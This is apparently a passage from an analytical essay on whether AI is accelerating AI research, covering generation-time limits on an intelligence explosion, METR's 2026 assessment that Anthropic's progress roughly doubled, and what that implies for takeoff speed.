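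One reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company learned to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, any researcher with a laptop could experiment with models that good. But the company would also use those algorithms to improve its best models. If the models used in experiments have to improve as much for the results to stay useful, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments the company can run.

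A better reply is that AIs doing research could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AIs might also find errors before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Some improvements, such as better prompts and better tools, don't need large training runs.

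If a laboratory learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, it could run ten times as many on the same chips. That would speed up research considerably, but only once. To keep progress accelerating, the AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each computing operation, and we don't know how long they could do that.

Training data might also limit progress, more in some fields than in others. Models have recently improved at mathematics and programming partly by making many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and learning from the results. This method suits AI research, where an AI can try a change and measure the result, better than biology, where experiments may be slow, expensive and hard to interpret. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving AI well before it becomes superhuman at designing medicines.

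### The time it takes to go round the loop

The formula for S also assumes that every improvement makes the AI workforce more productive immediately. In practice, a company often has to train a new model first, and the longest training runs take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time, and shows that it has a decisive effect on what kind of growth is possible.

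When r is above 1, the doublings in the formula get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time. At r = 2, with a first doubling of four months, they would all be over after 13.7 months. A chart of S would have a vertical asymptote at that date, meaning that S would pass every finite level before then. Ord doubts that any researcher in the field expects software to become infinitely good on a particular day. The asymptote means that the formula must stop working before that date, though it might describe a great deal of progress first.

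If the loop advances in separate rounds, it produces an asymptote only if the gains from all the rounds add up without limit and the times they take add up to a finite total. For example, if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of rounds takes two years in total. Adding the same amount of capability in each round would then be enough to produce an asymptote.

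Now suppose that the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. They still get shorter, but their total length grows without limit. By any given date, the loop has completed only a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are. An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough that the total length of the rounds stays finite.

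This leaves room for growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, such as that of a quantity whose logarithm grows exponentially. Such cases are rare in ordinary continuous models, but Ord thinks they are the normal result once we take the length of the loop into account. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure never reaches an asymptote, though a forecaster might conclude from the first three months that it was heading for one.

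A fixed training time slows progress in the earlier example. Suppose the AI researchers collect ideas for three months, and the company then trains new models one after another, each taking three months. Each run uses every idea found before it started, and the latest finished model does the research. At r = 2, the company reaches a thousandfold improvement after 33 months instead of 13. At r = 1.2, it takes 51 months instead of 25.

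The training runs also make progress less smooth. At r = 2, the model completed in month 33 is about 4.6 times as productive as its predecessor, and the next two models are 7.5 and 15 times as productive as the ones before them. At the initial pace of one doubling every four months, a fifteenfold gain would have taken nearly 16 months. The takeoff is slower than in the smooth version, but people who see only the finished models would see a series of growing jumps.

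A company could try to shorten its training runs. If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, it could cut the length of a run to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Davidson and Eth calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they would fit into eight months. But efficiency that goes into shorter runs can't also go into better models, so the loop needs returns to research that are high enough to allow both. Davidson estimated separately that the need for training might make the time between full automation and superhuman AI up to three times as long.

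Ord considers it highly unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the software around it in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips can take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI replaces slow human work in the research process, then become a very fast exponential when the generation time can't fall much further, and finally flatten as the software approaches its limits.

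This makes an explosion harder to forecast. Ord shows that we can't tell from returns measured over a short period whether growth will end in an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future path. The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon could rise to infinity if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it were still poor at other things. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. He also points out that progress could be dangerously fast without any asymptote. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

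If every substantial improvement takes a three-month training run, a takeoff can be fast on Bostrom's scale only if a single run covers most of the distance from human level to superintelligence. That is unlikely with language models, but training time would be less of an obstacle if AI researchers discovered something like Byrnes's brain-like algorithm. He estimates that training such a system to human level would take at most about 2 × 10²² operations, which a cluster that performs 10²⁷ operations in three months could complete in under three minutes. Training would take longer in practice because many steps must run in sequence, but the generation time might still fall from months to days or hours. An automated search could have the same advantage if it used small learners that take little compute to train. The research loop is therefore most likely to cause a fast takeoff if it finds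 a training method much quicker than the one it started with.

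## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and by how much?

In the autumn of 2026, METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks with a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR's staff did not all agree on it, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

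Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on METR's estimate. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and analyzed company data. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reproduces METR's list of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) The list includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff, how much code they wrote, and spending on running AI agents. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

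METR took no payment, but it gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

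### Two years of progress in one

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines test results into a single score. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AECI also covers models that nobody outside the company has used, and probably uses more tests than Epoch's index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

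The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but this kind of index also depends on an assumption about how hard its tasks are relative to one another. Suppose last year's best model could solve tasks up to a difficulty of 100, and this year's can solve a further group. If those further tasks are rated 110, this year's model scores 10 points higher, and if they are rated 120, it scores 20 points higher for solving the same tasks. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

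Including unreleased models makes the acceleration easier to see and more likely to be lasting. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

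The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this result among the report's main limitations. METR says the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understate how good they were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Catching up could also explain part of the difference. Suppose the record across all companies rises by 15 points in a year, and a company that starts 5 points behind ends the year holding the record. That company has gained 20 points, a third more than the record did, though the field has not sped up. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive than it is. Epoch's public index, which follows the best model from any company,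 stayed close to its trend over the same months. The index leaves out unreleased models, so this doesn't contradict METR, but the acceleration has so far been found at only one company.

### Compute, hiring or AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute could have sped up progress only by growing faster than before. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and supplied half of all progress, doubling the pace through compute alone would have required tripling its contribution, which means growing 64-fold a year (4³ = 64). METR had the company's figures for training compute, and even a fraction of that change would be hard to miss.

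Several other explanations remain. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Better data or a lucky run of ideas could also have helped. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when progress first picked up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

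Readers can't retrace how METR arrived at 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. METR describes the figure as a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. The finding about compute is therefore considerably firmer than the finding about AI. Ruling out compute doesn't show how much AI contributed relative to the other remaining causes.

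The interviews at least suggest how AI could have had such an effect. Brinsa reports that, according to one researcher, coding up a single idea used to take a day or more, so the staff skipped some experiments. With AI's help they now test many more ideas. Employees told METR that AI still mainly assists people and seldom contributes research entirely by itself, though there were signs that this would soon change. McCandlish says AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

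In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, employees also said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees answered these polls by clicking on an emoji, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, citing research that shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in that survey as a negative one.

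### How much faster the researchers would have to be

A twelvefold gain in personal productivity and a twofold gain in progress could both be roughly right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public report.

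Cotra first separates software from compute. Researchers improve the software, while compute grows at its old rate, so the whole increase has to come from software. If software used to supply half of all progress, it has to advance three times as fast to double the total. If it used to supply two thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because METR's figure is uncertain and partly because AI may not have caused all of the increase.

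She then separates labour from experiments. In a simple model, the rate of software progress depends equally on the researchers' work and on the compute available for testing their ideas:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays on its previous trend, making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. A tenfold gain here is like giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes. Cotra stresses that this differs from employing ten times as many people, who rarely get ten times as much done.

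There is a second route to a figure for labour, which starts from code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July, METR (2026) worked out what this might mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and their output of code rises by a factor M, then one standard economic model gives

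gain in research output = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, the gain is about 2.8. Other standard models also gave gains above 2. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. But the calculation leaves out any help with tasks other than coding.

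Cotra's model can also run forwards, from a gain in labour to a gain in overall progress. The table does this for the estimate based on code and for the two polls, with diminishing returns left out:

| Gain in research labour | Software progress | Overall, if software supplied half | Overall, if software supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (from code) | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
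| 6 (earlier poll) | 2.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 (October poll) | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

The lowest value in METR's plausible range, 1.3, is therefore what we would expect if AI had mostly sped up coding. A full doubling would require roughly the gains that employees report. The polls are such weak evidence that their agreement with Cotra's tenfold estimate shouldn't count for much, but the published figures for code, labour and progress are at least consistent with one another.

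### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its precautions, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Because the comparison is with the fastest earlier rate, an unusually slow stretch can't lower the threshold.

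In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version that METR read was less certain, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

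Anthropic's published estimates then rose in small steps. It reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. In early November, it wrote in the prospectus for its public share offering that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The disagreement is partly about which methods to use. Because the estimate is so uncertain and the threshold is exactly 2, it would be unwise to read much into the date when Anthropic declares that it has met the threshold.

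Anthropic also tracks who does its AI research and development. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the result.

We can infer little about speed from this share. If the 26 per cent is a share of the time people would have needed, and Claude now does that part instantly while everything else takes as long as before, all the work together would take 74 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. For a speed-up of 2 times, AI would also have to help a great deal with the other 74 per cent, which is what Anthropic's employees describe.

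On 6 September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such an intern could save researchers a lot of time, but OpenAI's claim doesn't include an estimate of how much it has sped up the improvement of the company's models. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

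### Why the doubling might not last

Several sceptical arguments from before November are still relevant. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that AI was automating mostly short tasks and that research has diminishing returns. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have pointed to the rising cost of research. Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues argued that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Neither Naam nor Cunningham's group had METR's data on unreleased models when they wrote.

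METR's finding weakens the claim that nothing unusual is happening, at least at Anthropic. It does much less to answer the point about self-sustaining loops, because Anthropic kept adding people and computers throughout the period. We therefore can't infer from its progress what AI would achieve if those stopped growing, which is the case that the estimates of r, the returns to research, were about.

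Diminishing returns also make a doubled pace difficult to sustain. Suppose the old rate of software progress required total research input, labour and experiments combined, to double every year. Doubling that rate would require the input to quadruple every year. If hiring and new hardware still provide only one doubling a year, AI has to provide the other. In Cotra's model labour has half the weight, so the gain from AI would have to quadruple each year, from 3 to 12 to 48. A single gain of 12 would speed up progress at first, but the effect would gradually fade.

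The two polls are consistent with the more dramatic possibility, since the reported gain doubled within months. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. A measure of labour that didn't depend on people's impressions would be much better. For example, a repeated experiment could compare researchers' work on similar projects with and without the newest model.

A shortage of compute for experiments is another possible limit, and METR's result is evidence about how tight it is. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could make software progress at most twice as fast while compute for experiments kept growing as before. Overall progress could then be at most 1.5 times as fast if software had supplied half of it, or about 1.7 times if it had supplied two thirds. If AI truly doubled the pace of overall progress,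 that would be evidence against such a tight bottleneck, but a true speed-up of 1.3 times would be consistent with it. Faster growth in compute for experiments could complicate this inference, because METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute as the cause.

METR found no evidence of a serious limit on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data within the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion. Its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as more detailed information came in. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these limits.

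Finally, AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI companies can train their models directly on such tasks. Progress on open-ended work might be slower. For example, a model that sets up experiments quickly may still choose uninteresting ones. On the other hand, METR notes that real-world impact has sometimes grown faster than the index. For now, the doubled pace is best treated as a fact about the kind of work that benchmarks measure and a plausible guess about other work.

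### Who changed their minds

The result surprised many people who follow this question most closely. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute seemed likely to prevent one. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Both figures are below METR's central estimate, though 1.3 is also the low figure that METR said would not surprise it.

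Cotra considers the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. If each gain in capability speeds up the researchers further, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers, including the team behind *AI 2027*, had projected. That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, which a single year of data can't establish.

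Todd seems to have changed his view a good deal since earlier in the year, when he thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress much. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

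Such dates depend on the shape of the curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose from about 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the six months to August. If it continues in a straight line, it will pass 50 per cent in February 2027 and reach 100 per cent a year later. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it will already be above 90 per cent in February 2027. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and neither curve allows for the possibility that the last few tasks will be much harder to automate.

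Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly, because he had already expected rapid acceleration. He puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and wonders why the report surprised so many people, given what the companies had been saying. He is very pessimistic about where this progress leads, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that a bottleneck may appear.

The evidence also bears on the older argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Models that speed up research but can't do it alone look very much like the slightly worse versions that Christiano expected to come first. They fit less well with the idea that AI contributes little to its own improvement until someone adds a final missing part. But Christiano's slow takeoff also requires world output to double over four years, and there would be no time for that if superintelligence arrived within a year or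 two and transformed the economy soon afterwards. In that case, AI could have improved gradually, as he expected, while the economy gave less warning than he predicted.

### Months, years or days

Doubling the pace of AI progress would not by itself produce a fast takeoff. By Greenblatt's figures, the gap between top human experts and strongly superhuman AI is equivalent to about 38,000 times as much compute. If hardware for training grew fourfold and software became three times as efficient each year, the combined effect would be like having twelve times as much compute each year, and AI would cross the gap in a little over four years. At twice that pace it would take about two years, and at ten times that pace about five months. All three would be medium takeoffs on Bostrom's scale.

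To cross the same gap in a week, progress would have to run at about 220 times the old pace, nearly seven doublings beyond METR's estimate. Reaching that speed would take almost seven years if the pace doubled every year, or about twenty months if it doubled every three months. Steady acceleration during a long approach to the human level could therefore make the final stretch very short.

The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased Anthropic models, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. New models therefore appeared roughly every one or two months. These intervals are only a rough guide to the generation time, because successive models may share most of their training, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much each contributed to the next. But a takeoff of days would need either a cycle many times shorter than this or an enormous gain from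 a single model, and the published data show no sign of either. A takeoff of months fits the data better if the acceleration continues. If the acceleration fades as the easy ideas run out, the data are compatible with a takeoff of several years.
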